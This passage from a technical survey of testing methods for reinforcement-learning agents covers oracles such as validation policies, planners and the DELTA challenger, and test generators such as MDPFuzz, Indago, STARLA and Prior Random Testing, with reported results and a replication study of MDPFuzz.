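The index also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, so anyone who uses it has to choose the zero point as carefully as the threshold. In another environment, three predators chase a prey, and each predator's reward at every step is minus its distance from the prey. Suppose two predators stay close and end with totals of −1 each, while the third lags behind and ends with −10. The index is 144/306, or 0.47. If every predator also receives a bonus of 11 points per episode, the totals become 10, 10 and 1, and the index rises to 441/603, or 0.73. When all episodes have the same length, the bonus does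 not change which behaviour is best, but with a threshold of 0.6 it turns a failure into a pass.

### Easier versions of a solved task

None of these conditions shows whether the agent could have avoided the failure. Metamorphic testing can sometimes show this by comparing two runs of the same policy. According to He and colleagues, Eniser and co-workers (2022) used manually designed "relaxations", which are easier versions of a test case, as oracles for policies. A policy that solves the original test case should also solve the relaxation.

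In Lava, one of the tasks that Mehta and colleagues use, an agent has to cross a grid to a goal square without stepping on lava. Suppose a policy crosses a 5×5 grid with six lava squares in 11 actions. The tester then removes two lava squares and runs the policy again from the same start.

1. The old route still works, because removing lava can't block it. The easier task is therefore solvable, in 11 actions or fewer.
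2. If the policy now steps on lava or wanders until time runs out, it has failed a task that it could have solved by repeating its earlier actions.
3. If it reaches the goal in 14 actions, it has taken at least three more than necessary.

The tester can reach this verdict by running two episodes, without a second policy or knowledge of the best route. But the relation only applies when the policy solves the original task. A policy that walks into lava on every grid never violates it, so the tester also needs a hard condition.

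Someone also has to find changes that really do make the task easier. In MountainCar, a stronger engine isn't necessarily such a change. The car can only push at full force or not at all, so with a stronger engine it can't repeat its old movements, and the old solution isn't evidence about the new task. In a simulated street, removing one car may change how the other drivers behave. A similar objection from He and colleagues is that Decictor, a tool that looks for bad routes planned by self-driving cars, relies on relations specific to driving and on already knowing some of the optimal paths.

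### Test cases that nobody could pass

A fuzzer also produces failures that aren't close to any task the policy has solved. Some of these begin in states from which no policy could succeed, and counting them makes the policy look worse than it is.

Ruling out impossible cases by hand is difficult. In CARLA, whether the car can complete its route depends on many constraints that nobody has written down. Even in MountainCar, it's easy to rule out a solvable case by mistake. Kang and colleagues fixed the car's starting velocity to avoid "invalid" cases, such as a car at rest at the bottom of the valley. But the task normally starts close to that state, and trained policies get out of it by swinging back and forth.

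Their automatic check is better. It is a form of differential testing, in which a tester runs two systems on the same test case and compares the results. For each task, they took a second policy, trained independently and chosen because it rarely fails, and used it as a *validation policy*:

| Agent under test | Validation policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| passes | passes or fails | no failure |
| fails | passes | counted as a failure |
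| fails | fails | discarded, because the task may be impossible |

A failure that passes this check is convincing, because another policy has shown that the task was possible. But the check also discards true failures that the two policies share (last row).

In CARLA, the agent under test failed 7.2% of random test cases and the validation policy failed 2.5%. The rule discards only failures that the two share, so it can discard at most about 35% of the agent's failures on these cases. In MountainCar and BipedalWalker, the validation policies failed none of the random test cases, so the rule should discard almost none of the agents' failures.

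This limit doesn't apply to test cases from a fuzzer, because a fuzzer searches for difficult situations, where both policies are more likely to fail. Shared failures may also be among the most important. If two driving policies learned in simulators that never included a certain kind of junction, both may crash there, and the crash won't be counted. A tester who uses this rule should keep the discarded cases and have somebody look at a sample.

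AIProbe, the tool that Mehta and colleagues built, uses a planner instead of a second policy. The planner is a program that looks for any sequence of actions that completes the task:

1. AIProbe generates 10,000 combinations of an environment and a task. It divides the range of each parameter into equal intervals and samples from all of them, so that the test cases are spread out.
2. The planner tries sequences of actions in the simulator. It estimates how far it still is from the goal and backs up when it reaches an unsafe state. If it finds no solution, a slower breadth-first search, which goes through the possible sequences from the shortest upwards, checks that none exists.
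3. AIProbe then runs the agent on the tasks that the planner solved. If the agent fails one of these, AIProbe reports an agent error. If the planner found no solution, it reports an environment error.

The table gives average results for the standard agent in each task.

| Task | Solvable | Judged impossible | Agent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,975 | 25 | 263 |
| Cooperative navigation | 9,939 | 48 | 98 |
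| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 |
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 |

In Lava, a tester without the planner would have recorded 6,815 failures for an agent that made no errors. This agent plans its route from a model of the grid instead of using a trained policy, but the same problem arises with trained policies. When the researchers removed the information about lava from the agent's model, AIProbe found about 2,140 agent errors.

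The method works less well in larger tasks. In Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, AIProbe's planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 test cases, leaving them without a verdict. Some of the "impossible" verdicts are also doubtful, because the planner samples sequences of actions rather than trying them all, and so can miss a solution. In a separate comparison with a 30-minute limit per case, the planner judged 817 Flappy Bird cases impossible, while breadth-first search could establish this for only 20. In Lava, where both searches could finish, they agreed exactly.

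AIProbe also needs a simulator that always responds to the same actions in the same way, and BipedalWalker's physics engine doesn't quite do that. The agent failed 7,880 of 10,000 cases in BipedalWalker, and AIProbe couldn't determine whether the agent or the environment was responsible for any of these failures.

The planner and the validation policy tend to make opposite mistakes. A validation policy can be too weak and excuse failures that a better policy would have avoided. A planner can be too strong, because it can try a route in the simulator, fall into a pit and back up, while the agent gets one attempt and has only its sensor data. If the pit is out of sensor range, a solution exists but the agent had no way to detect it. The agent is clearly at fault when a validation policy with the same sensors succeeds, but if only the planner succeeds, someone should check what the agent's sensors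 could detect.

### DELTA: a challenger trained on the agent's own record

A validation policy only helps to judge failures that a hard condition has already found. The tool DELTA uses a second policy to look for less obvious failures, in which an episode went well but could have gone better. Since nobody knows the best possible return, DELTA searches for a policy that does better than the agent under test in at least some situations.

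Training another good policy from scratch can take weeks for a large system. DELTA avoids this by reusing data from ordinary safety testing:

1. A fuzzer called CureFuzz tests the agent for two hours, looking for safety failures. DELTA records every state, action, reward and next state.
2. DELTA trains a second policy, the *challenger*, on this record. It uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of data without any new interaction with the environment.
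3. A second fuzzer runs for another two hours. It picks a starting state, alters it slightly and runs both policies from there.
4. DELTA reports an "optimality bug" if R(challenger) > R(agent) + δ, where R is the return of the episode and δ is a threshold that the tester can set. It was zero in all the experiments.

A policy can learn to beat the agent from a record of the agent's own behaviour, because the record contains good and bad decisions from many episodes and offline learning can combine the good parts of different ones. The policy only needs to do better from one starting state to show that the agent could have earned more reward there.

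He and colleagues tried three ways of training the challenger. The most productive was BCQ, a method that keeps the challenger's actions close to those in the record. The second fuzzer prioritizes starting states that lead to unfamiliar situations, where the challenger wins by a large margin, or where the two policies behave differently. The margin criterion has the largest effect on the total number of issues found. Removing it reduced the number in Acrobot from 5,450 to about 2,240.

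These are the results for the five environments, averaged over five runs:

| Environment | Agent's mean return | Challenger's mean return | Issues found by DELTA | Issues found by the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 72 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 1,959 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 3,869 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 1,261 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,150 |

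DELTA found an average of 2,518 issues per environment and, on average, 50.2% more than the best baseline. The baselines were three existing policy fuzzers, CureFuzz, MDPFuzz and GMT. DELTA and the baselines all used the same challenger as their oracle, so the comparison shows that DELTA is better at finding starting states where the challenger wins, but not whether those states are worth finding.

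DELTA assumes that both the policy and the environment are deterministic. In that case, one run of each policy is enough, and every reported issue shows that a higher return was possible. If the environment is random, the challenger may have achieved a higher return by chance.

For random environments, He et al. propose running each policy five times from the same state and reporting an issue only if the challenger does significantly better (one-sided Mann–Whitney test, 5% level). In a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, they found 88 issues, compared with 1,739 in the version without wind. Part of the drop must be because the extra runs leave time to test fewer starting states.

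Some of the 88 reported issues may be false alarms. With five runs each, two equally good policies would trigger the test in nearly 1 of every 20 starting states, so testing about 1,850 states would be enough to produce 88 reports by chance. The researchers describe no correction for the number of states tested. Chance probably doesn't explain all the reports, though, since the baselines found only 25 to 32 issues with the same test and time limit.

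### Is a slightly lower return a bug?

With δ at zero, DELTA reports a bug whenever the challenger does better than the agent, however small the difference. In MountainCar, it reports a bug if the agent takes 121 steps to reach the top and the challenger takes 120. The mean returns of the two policies differ by only 1.6 steps. He and colleagues count the issues but don't report how large the differences were, so we can't tell how many of the 3,752 are large enough to matter.

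In Acrobot, the challenger is slightly worse than the agent on average, yet DELTA found more issues there than in any other environment. Any two policies of similar quality that behave differently will each outperform the other from some starting states. If the tester had swapped the agent and challenger, DELTA would probably have found thousands of "bugs" in the challenger too. The number of issues therefore depends on how much the two policies differ as well as on how good the agent is.

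It also exaggerates the number of separate problems. Grouping the agent's episodes by similarity reduced the thousands of issues in MountainCar to three or four patterns of behaviour, but in Walker2D even the loosest grouping left about 445.

The best argument for taking small differences seriously is that they turned out to be useful for further training. When He and colleagues trained the agents further on the episodes in which the challenger had won, the mean return rose in all five environments, by 12% in Walker2D. A new round of safety fuzzing also found fewer failures in every environment, with the number in MountainCar falling from 167 to 37. But they did not compare these agents with agents that had the same extra training on other data. In CartPole and MountainCar, a challenger trained on the whole safety record with the same learning method did almost as well as the improved agent,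 so the selected episodes may not have been essential there.

In ordinary software, a sorting function is faulty if it breaks a stated time limit, but not just because another one is 1% faster. The same standard makes sense for policies. An episode with a slightly lower return shows room for improvement, but it is a failure only if the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance. In DELTA, δ sets that tolerance. If each step takes a warehouse robot one second and delays of less than ten seconds don't matter, δ should be 10. A team that leaves δ at zero should list the results as possible improvements, separately from collisions and falls.

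A larger δ doesn't help if the reward is wrong. DELTA uses the reward to define good performance, so a challenger that drives faster and closer to other cars counts as better if doing so earns more reward. He and colleagues regard the design of the reward as a separate problem and suggest adding any missing concern to it before running DELTA again, which works for concerns that someone has already thought of.

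### Expert judgement

A person watching an episode can notice problems that no rule mentions, such as a robot that reaches its goal but frightens everyone on the way. This makes expert judgement the most flexible oracle, but it is also the slowest. Zhang and colleagues add that it depends on the experience and state of mind of the available experts.

They also have evidence that experts can be very unreliable. They asked experts to decide whether training programs contained bugs by judging the agents that the programs produced. Half of the programs had bugs. The paper reports only the percentages by which the automatic oracle did better, but we can work out the experts' own results from these. The experts were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. They reported bugs in about two thirds of the buggy programs and about two thirds of the correct ones.

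A hidden bug in a learning algorithm may affect the agent only subtly, which makes it much harder to notice than a car hitting a wall. *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation*, an earlier paper from the same group, reports that human judges did well in simpler tests but fell behind an automatic oracle in complex ones. Experts are probably most useful for watching a small sample of episodes and writing down whatever looks wrong as conditions that a program can check in every episode.

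### Oracles for the training program

Testers usually have no correct policy to compare with a training program's output. Both papers from this group solve this problem with invented tasks for which the tester knows the answer.

*Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation* starts by choosing an "intended policy" at random. This is a list of reference states, each with an ideal action. A new reward function then pays the agent for following the list. To measure how well it does so, the oracle uses fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true:

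compliance = (closeness to the nearest reference state) × (closeness to its ideal action)

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the list includes "at 50 km/h, use 60% throttle" and the agent uses 45% throttle at 52 km/h. If the speed scores 0.8 and the throttle 0.5 on the tester's scales, the compliance for that step is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the program works, the agent's compliance should rise during training. The oracle labels the program "Buggy" if compliance doesn't rise, or if it levels off and then drops sharply for several steps in a row.

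The method that Zhang and colleagues tested against the experts generates random systems from control theory for which a stable controller is known to exist. Each system has a quantity, similar to energy, that always falls under that controller. The program under test trains its own controller, with a reward for keeping this quantity low. The oracle then places the system in many random states and checks whether the quantity falls after one step. If too many trained controllers fail this check, the oracle reports a bug.

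Averaged over different settings, the method found only 55.7% of the buggy programs, but 94.6% of the programs it reported did have bugs. One of the strictest settings, used in the comparison with the experts, found about 80% of the buggy programs, but about a quarter of its reports were false alarms.

Both methods can also fail a correct program because its settings are poor, such as a learning rate that is too high for the invented task. Because they replace the project's reward function with their own, they can't detect a mistake in the original. For example, the program that trains a spaceship to land too fast would pass if its learning algorithm were correct.

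## Generating the situations to test

A fuzzer for ordinary code changes a byte, runs the program and detects almost immediately whether the input reached a new branch. Someone testing a policy has to pick a starting situation, run the policy from it for hundreds of steps, and use the recorded episode to decide which situation to try next. Researchers have tried several ways of making that decision. Most published results come from each method's designers, who also chose the tasks and the methods used for comparison.

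### Why the search is hard

A test case consists of two numbers in MountainCar and 66 in CARLA, of which fuzzers can change 63. Kang and colleagues use 15 numbers for BipedalWalker.

Testing every combination of only two values for each number that can change in CARLA would require about 9 × 10^18 test cases. At 18 seconds per episode, running them all would take about five trillion years. The same approach requires 32,768 test cases in BipedalWalker and four in MountainCar.

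Many combinations also make no sense. Biagiola and Tonella (2023) set rules for valid test cases in each of their tasks in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*. A car that has to park itself can't have another car in its target space, and a driving track can't cross itself or contain a bend of more than 170 degrees. A generator has to check every new test case against rules like these to remove the most obvious impossible cases before the simulator runs them.

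The effect of a change is also delayed. If a tester moves the car in MountainCar slightly to the left, the policy may push in a different direction at the first step, which changes the timing of every later swing. The tester may not know until step 200 whether the change matters.

An adversarial attack avoids the delay by targeting a single decision. It slightly alters what the agent observes at some step so that the agent picks a worse action. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* objects that the altered observation may describe a state that could never occur. If the car is at −0.5 and moving slowly, no push can put it at 0.2 one step later, so a bad response to that observation doesn't show that the policy drives badly. The response does show how the policy would handle a broken position sensor, which may be worth testing separately.

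*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) avoids unrealistic states by choosing only the starting configuration and changing nothing after the agent's first action. Most policy fuzzers do the same.

### Backtracking from dead ends

One of the first testing methods designed for policies looks for dangerous situations without involving the policy at all. Tappler and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 on the video game Super Mario Bros.:

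1. A search program plays the level itself, trying one action after another.
2. When Mario dies, the program backs up to the last state with an untried action. If every action from a state leads to a dead end, that state is a dead end too.
3. The program stops when it reaches the end of the level. After it removes the dead ends, the remaining path is the *reference trace*, which solves the level but not necessarily well.
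4. Any state on this path from which one action leads into a dead end is a *boundary state*.

In a small example from the paper, the program visits eleven states, s0 to s10, and six of them are dead ends. The remaining path is s0, s1, s6, s7, s10. The boundary states are s1 and s7, because the program took a wrong action from each of them before it found the right one.

To test an agent, the tester replays the actions of the reference trace up to a boundary state and then lets the agent play for 40 steps. The agent fails if Mario dies in that time. Since the game and the agent can both behave randomly, Tappler and colleagues ran each test case ten times.

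The idea comes from ordinary software testing. If a form accepts ages from 18 to 65, testers try 17, 18, 65 and 66, because programmers often make mistakes at the limits. A tester learns nothing by putting an agent just beyond a boundary state, where every choice leads to death, so Tappler and colleagues instead added starting points a few steps earlier or later on the reference trace. In another set of tests, they went back k steps from each boundary state and tried every sequence of k actions before handing over to the agent. With five possible actions and k = 2, this gives 25 test cases for each boundary state.

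The tests covered agents with different sets of available actions. The agent with the most actions failed about 38% of the basic boundary tests, and the agent with only two actions failed 10%. Each basic test started next to a dead end, so these rates don't measure how often the agents fail in ordinary play. Boundary states early in the level caused the fewest failures, presumably because the agents had practised there most. Tests that started a few steps away from a boundary state found failures that the basic tests had missed.

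The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a computer cluster. The search needs no access to the agent, so a tester can use the same test cases for every agent trained on that level. But the search program has to be able to solve the task. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this can take a lot of computing on a difficult task, and that the search isn't guaranteed to find any boundary states. The search also finds dangers only along one route through one level, and an agent that takes a different route may meet others.

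Tappler and colleagues also used the reference trace to test performance. A genetic algorithm altered the trace to produce varied routes with high rewards, and the agents took over at different points along them. At first, only the well-trained agent with two actions earned more than the routes themselves. The fully trained agent with the most actions was the least safe, which suggests that the penalty for losing a life was too small. Across all agents and stages of training, though, agents with higher average rewards usually failed less often, with a correlation of −0.7 between average reward and frequency of failure.

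### Low rewards and unfamiliar states

The fuzzer MDPFuzz relies on a similar link between reward and failure, but within the episodes of a single agent. It keeps a pool of starting situations, like a fuzzer for ordinary code, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a situation from the pool, with a preference for those in which a small change has a large effect on the agent's total reward.
2. Change it slightly and run the agent from there.
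3. Estimate how likely the resulting sequence of states is, given the sequences from earlier episodes. MDPFuzz does this with a Gaussian mixture model, a probability distribution made up of several bell curves.
4. Add the changed situation to the pool if the estimate is below a threshold, or if the agent earned less than it did from the original situation.

The fuzzer uses the mixture model instead of a branch counter to detect when a test case has reached new states. This method is less definite than counting branches, because the result depends on the threshold and on how well a few bell curves fit the states.

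The tester has to record states and rewards but doesn't need access to the policy's network. The main drawback is computing time, as a later replication also noted. When Lin and colleagues tried MDPFuzz on Humanoid, a simulated robot whose starting state has 47 numbers, it took about 553 seconds to analyse one test case. Preparing the 2,000 initial test cases they wanted would have taken more than 12 days, so they switched off the mixture model for that task.

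CureFuzz, the fuzzer that collected DELTA's data, uses a "curiosity" score to measure how novel a test case is. According to Kang and colleagues, it chooses which situations to change by balancing novelty against the chance of causing a failure. To save simulation time, SeqDivFuzz stops an episode early if it appears to repeat what earlier episodes have shown.

Quality-diversity methods look for variety in the agent's behaviour rather than in the test cases. Mazouni and colleagues tried two of them, including MAP-Elites, which divides possible behaviours into the cells of a grid. For a lander, each cell might represent a combination of landing position and speed. Each new test case goes into the cell that matches what the agent did, and if the cell is occupied, only the test case with the lower return is kept. At the end, the tester uses the oracle to identify the failures. Mazouni and colleagues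 report finding more diverse faults than a dedicated policy-testing tool did, without running more tests. But the tester has to choose which features of behaviour define the grid, and if two failures differ only in other features, they fall into the same cell and only one is kept.

Another group trained a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, on ordinary test cases and used it to produce unusual ones. This approach doesn't need states or rewards from the agent's episodes. When Lin and colleagues tried it, training didn't converge, and the model produced test cases outside the permitted range, which they had to move to the edge of that range. In MountainCar, only one of 20 runs found a failure, although each of the other 19 tried 100,000 test cases.

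### Predicting failures without running the agent

When a simulator is slow, it helps to predict which test cases are likely to expose failures before running them. Training provides data for these predictions, because most agents practise in thousands of different configurations and fail in some of them.

Biagiola and Tonella built a tool called Indago around this idea:

1. Take the log of configurations from training and whether the agent passed or failed in each. Discard the early part, when the agent was still acting almost at random.
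2. Train a small neural network to predict from a configuration whether the agent will fail.
3. Start from a configuration in which the agent failed during training. Calculate how strongly each number affects the prediction, and change the most influential one in the direction that makes failure more likely.
4. Repeat this for a few seconds without running the agent, then run it once on the configuration with the highest predicted chance of failure.

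Suppose a parking agent once failed to reach a space with a car next to it, but later learned how. Indago might start the agent's car facing the opposite way. The agent may still be weak in that kind of situation, and the extra difficulty could make it fail again.

Biagiola and Tonella tried several versions of the search on parking, a walking Humanoid robot and a driving task. The table gives the average number of failures in 100 test cases. The sampling method uses the same kind of predictor but only picks the most promising configuration from a large random set.

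| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago with hill climbing (changes one test case step by step) | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago with a genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The paper's main claim is that Indago finds 50% more failures than earlier techniques. That figure compares hill climbing with sampling, and the difference is closer to 42% when calculated from the rounded figures in the table. Hill climbing found more failures in Humanoid and driving, but the two methods tied in parking. The genetic algorithm found nearly four times as many failures as sampling, but Biagiola and Tonella prefer hill climbing because the failures it found were more varied.

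A much simpler method is to rerun the configurations in which the agents failed during training, leaving out the earliest. It did surprisingly well, finding 31 failures in parking, more than either version of Indago, and 13 in driving, about the same as hill climbing. It probably works only while the agent still has its old weaknesses. In a second experiment, with agents trained in easier versions of the tasks, rerunning old failures found only one or two failures per task. A version of Indago that predicted how close an episode would come to failure found 3, 12 and 10 in the three tasks.

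The predictor doesn't have to be accurate. In the parking task, only 24% of the configurations it labelled as failures in a separate test set were failures, and it missed 83% of the actual failures. The search still benefited because it only needed a rough indication of which changes made the task harder. The failures were also avoidable, since further training on these configurations taught the agents to handle them.

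STARLA, the tool from *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, is meant to reduce simulation further by cutting recorded episodes apart and joining the pieces. It can join two episodes at states that are nearly the same for the agent, meaning that the agent assigns similar values to every available action. To compare states, STARLA divides each action's value by a constant d and rounds up. With d = 1, values of 41.2 and 41.7 both become 42. If the results match for every action, STARLA puts the two states in the same group.

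Grouping reduced about 250,000 different CartPole states to 1,035 groups. A predictor that used only the groups present in an episode identified with 97% accuracy whether the agent had failed. Accuracy fell to 63% when the groups were too small and to 77% when there were only four.

A genetic algorithm then looks for episodes with a low return, a high predicted chance of failure, or actions that the agent only narrowly preferred to the alternatives. It sometimes alters a state slightly and runs the agent from there. Finally, STARLA runs the best episodes to check that the agent behaves as they predict. If the agent chooses a different action from the one in the spliced episode, the tool shows the agent the recorded state instead of the real one and tries again. The researchers justify this by saying that the states are similar and real sensors are noisy. But a failure that occurs only after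 this substitution is weaker evidence against the policy.

In CartPole, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures, compared with 1,789 for random testing with the same number of episodes. In MountainCar it found 466, compared with 390. But random testing caused a failure in about 33% of episodes in CartPole and 13% in MountainCar, so the results are little evidence of how STARLA would do on an agent that fails once in a thousand episodes. The search also took 89 minutes in CartPole and 65 in MountainCar. The researchers accept that random testing might find more failures in the same time if the simulator is fast.

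The STARLA paper describes the method as needing only the agent's training data, but it also uses the values that the agent's network assigns to actions. A tester who can see only the agent's chosen actions can't use it. The method also requires a fixed list of possible actions, which rules out agents that can set a steering wheel to any angle.

### When the reward gives no guidance

MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, STARLA and the quality-diversity methods all treat a low return as a sign that failure may be near. Lin and colleagues argue that this often doesn't work for well-trained agents. In their version of CartPole, every successful episode earns exactly 500 points, whether the pole stood still or almost fell at step 499. Returns differ between test cases only when the agent fails, so they can't help a tester find the first failure.

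In other tasks, following low returns can lead a fuzzer away from failures. Lin and colleagues mapped the returns in Lunar Lander and found low returns in the middle of the input range, where the agent landed safely. In MountainCar, by contrast, low returns surrounded the region where the agent failed, so a fuzzer that followed them would reach it quickly.

Their alternative, Prior Random Testing, doesn't use the agent's results. It spreads test cases as evenly as possible and starts with the ones a person would expect to be hardest. In BipedalWalker these would have larger obstacles, and in CARLA more vehicles on the road.

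The part that spreads the test cases extends an older method for ordinary software, adaptive random testing. If failures tend to occur in clusters, a test case far away from all the successful ones is more likely to find a failure. In one dimension, it's easy to find the point that is furthest from all existing points. Suppose the permitted range is 0 to 1 and the tester has already used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7:

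1. The gaps between neighbouring points are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle of the largest gap is 0.5, which is 0.2 away from the nearest existing point.
2. The end of the range, 1, is 0.3 away from the nearest point. This is further, so the next test is 1.
3. With 1 now in use, the point furthest from all the others is 0.5, so that comes next.

The method favours points at the ends of the range because they have a neighbour on only one side, so it tests extreme values early. This is useful if extreme values are difficult. In CartPole, the extreme values are the positions furthest from the centre and the highest speeds.

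With more dimensions, finding the furthest point exactly would take too long, so Prior Random Testing chooses one number at a time:

1. Find the dimension with the largest gap relative to its range, and choose a value in that gap as in the example.
2. Keep only the existing test cases whose value in this dimension is close to the new one.
3. Choose a value for the next dimension by looking at the gaps among these test cases, and continue until every dimension has a value.

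Each time, the method keeps a fraction N^(−1/M) of the test cases, where N is the number of test cases and M is the number of dimensions. With 100 test cases and two dimensions, the fraction is 0.1, so the method keeps the ten closest and looks for a gap among those. It also adds a little randomness to each choice, controlled by a setting called λ. A higher λ keeps the choice closer to its target.

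If the hardest value is in the middle of the range, the tester transforms each point t. On a range of 0 to 1, t becomes 0.5 − t in the lower half and 1.5 − t in the upper half. This moves 0 and 1 to the middle and keeps the points evenly spread. Lin and colleagues used this transformation for MountainCar, where they expected the hardest start to be at the bottom of the valley with no speed.

### How Prior Random Testing performed

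Lin and colleagues chose agents that rarely failed. In 100,000 random test cases, the agents failed 226 times in CartPole, 164 in Lunar Lander, 56 in MountainCar and 112 in Humanoid. They then ran each method 20 times and averaged the number of test cases it took to find the first failure.

| Method | CartPole | Lunar Lander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
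| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Diffusion model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58 to 87% fewer test cases than random testing, though in Humanoid its lead over CureFuzz and the quality-diversity search wasn't statistically significant. The results in CartPole and MountainCar fit the diagnosis. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz needed more than four times as many test cases as random testing in CartPole, where the return gives no guidance, while MDPFuzz did much better than every other method in MountainCar, where the return is informative.

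In MountainCar, the tester's guess was slightly wrong. Lin and colleagues expected the hardest starting position to be around −0.5, but the agent's failures were concentrated near −0.3. Prior Random Testing still found them because it also covers the rest of the range, but it needed more than four times as many test cases as MDPFuzz.

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz have one advantage in the comparison, because their counts seem to leave out the 2,000 successful test cases that each started with. In MountainCar, a random batch of that size has about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one failure, so a tester might find a failure before MDPFuzz starts.

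Counting only the first failure puts methods designed to find many failures at a disadvantage. These include MDPFuzz and the quality-diversity search, which can exploit a cluster of failures once they have found it. The first failure is the right thing to count for a team that wants to know whether an agent fails at all, but a team that needs thousands of failures for retraining should care more about the total.

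The results also depend on the limits of the input range, which Lin and colleagues partly set themselves. In CartPole, they let the cart start up to 0.9 units from the centre. With a limit of 0.1 units, the extreme positions would have been easy, and testing them first would have helped less.

More encouragingly, the same guesses seem to work for different agents. Lin and colleagues trained agents for CartPole, Lunar Lander and MountainCar with eight learning algorithms in total. In each task, they found clusters of failures in the regions they had expected to be difficult, whichever algorithm trained the agent. They also found isolated failures elsewhere, which only an even spread of test cases is likely to reveal.

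### Choosing a method

The first constraint is what the tester can observe or control:

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Random testing | a simulator and a permitted range for each number |
| Prior Random Testing | the same, plus a guess at the hardest values |
| Backtracking search | a task that a search program can solve, and a way to return to earlier states |
| MDPFuzz, CureFuzz | the states and rewards from each episode, plus some successful test cases to start with |
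| Quality-diversity search | states, actions and rewards, plus a description of behaviour |
| Indago | a log of training configurations and their outcomes |
| STARLA | training episodes, the agent's action values and a fixed list of actions |

A few hundred random test cases are a sensible start for almost any agent. If 10% of them fail, the team has enough failures to work on and doesn't need a more complicated generator. If the team has its training log, it should also rerun the failures from later in training. This takes very little work, and it beat Indago in one of Indago's three tasks. Both steps can show that an agent is bad, but a good result from either is weak evidence that failures are rare.

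When failures are too rare for random testing, the choice of method depends on how long an episode takes to simulate. In the MountainCar runs, MDPFuzz needed 96 test cases and 4.7 seconds to find a failure, while Prior Random Testing needed 444 test cases and 2.2 seconds. MDPFuzz spent nearly all the extra time on its analysis. It would have been faster than Prior Random Testing if each episode had taken more than about 0.012 seconds to simulate.

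If the same numbers of test cases were needed in a simulator as slow as CARLA, at 18 seconds each, MDPFuzz would need about half an hour of simulation and Prior Random Testing about 2.2 hours. Running 2,000 episodes to give MDPFuzz its starting pool would add ten hours, so MDPFuzz is more attractive to a team that already has recorded episodes. That team should also time MDPFuzz's analysis on a few of them, because the analysis took a long time in Humanoid.

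Knowledge of the task matters most when the reward is uninformative. A tester can check this by looking at the returns of a few hundred successful episodes. If the returns are all the same, as in CartPole, they can't guide a search for low returns, and a guess about what makes the task hard is likely to be more useful. If the returns vary and fall as the agent gets closer to failure, they can guide a fuzzer. With 66 numbers that interact, as in CARLA, it may be hard to guess which combinations are difficult, so a tester with a training log could use a predictor like Indago's to learn them from the log.

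## What comparisons of test generators show

Several research groups have built on MDPFuzz or used it as a baseline, so it matters whether its published results hold up. Its designers, Pang and colleagues, reported in 2022 that it found more failures with its mixture model, which detects unfamiliar episodes, than without it. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) found in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* that the version without the mixture model usually did better.

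### The replication of MDPFuzz

Pang and colleagues gave both versions 12 hours on each of four tasks: BipedalWalker, CARLA, aircraft collision avoidance and cooperative navigation. They did not include random testing. When Mazouni and Gotlieb tried to repeat the experiment with the original code, they found several mistakes:

- In the navigation task, the fuzzer stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The state changed as the episode ran, so the pool filled up with final states, and many later test cases began where an episode had already ended.
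- In BipedalWalker, about 20% of the mutations changed nothing.
- The code contained the simpler version only for BipedalWalker. Even there, it still calculated the mixture model's estimates and then ignored them, which slowed it down for no benefit.

They corrected the code and ran both versions three times on each task. The simpler version found more failures in every task except CARLA. In the navigation task, the uncorrected code reproduced the original paper's result and the corrected code reversed it, which suggests the mistakes were already there when Pang and colleagues ran their experiments.

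Speed explains part of the difference. Outside CARLA, the simpler version needed less than 6 hours to run as many test cases as the full version ran in 12. With a time limit, it's hard to tell whether the mixture model picks poor test cases or just takes too long to pick them.

A second experiment separated the two. Mazouni and Gotlieb rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and gave each one 5,000 test cases, however long that took. They added random testing and three more tasks (CartPole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, in which a taxi collects and delivers passengers). Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. The simpler fuzzer never found fewer failures than the full one, and it found 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance. The mixture model therefore didn't improve the choice of test cases, and it more than doubled the running time in every task except CARLA.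 Trying 20 combinations of the model's settings didn't help.

In CARLA, the full version did better in the first experiment, and the simpler version did 33% better in the second. Each version was run only three times per experiment, so neither result is strong evidence.

The exception among the seven tasks was Lunar Lander, where both fuzzers only tied with random testing. Its agent was the hardest to break, with a failure rate of about 0.5%. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran it from four million evenly spaced starting points and found that its failures were concentrated in certain regions. They had suspected that the failures were scattered evenly, which would have given the fuzzers no pattern to follow. The fuzzers did no better than random testing even though the failures were clustered, which suggests that they may also struggle with other agents that rarely fail.

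The replication is evidence against one way of measuring novelty but not against guided testing in general, because the simpler version still uses the reward to decide which situations to change and which to keep.

### Six methods, three tasks, 12 hours

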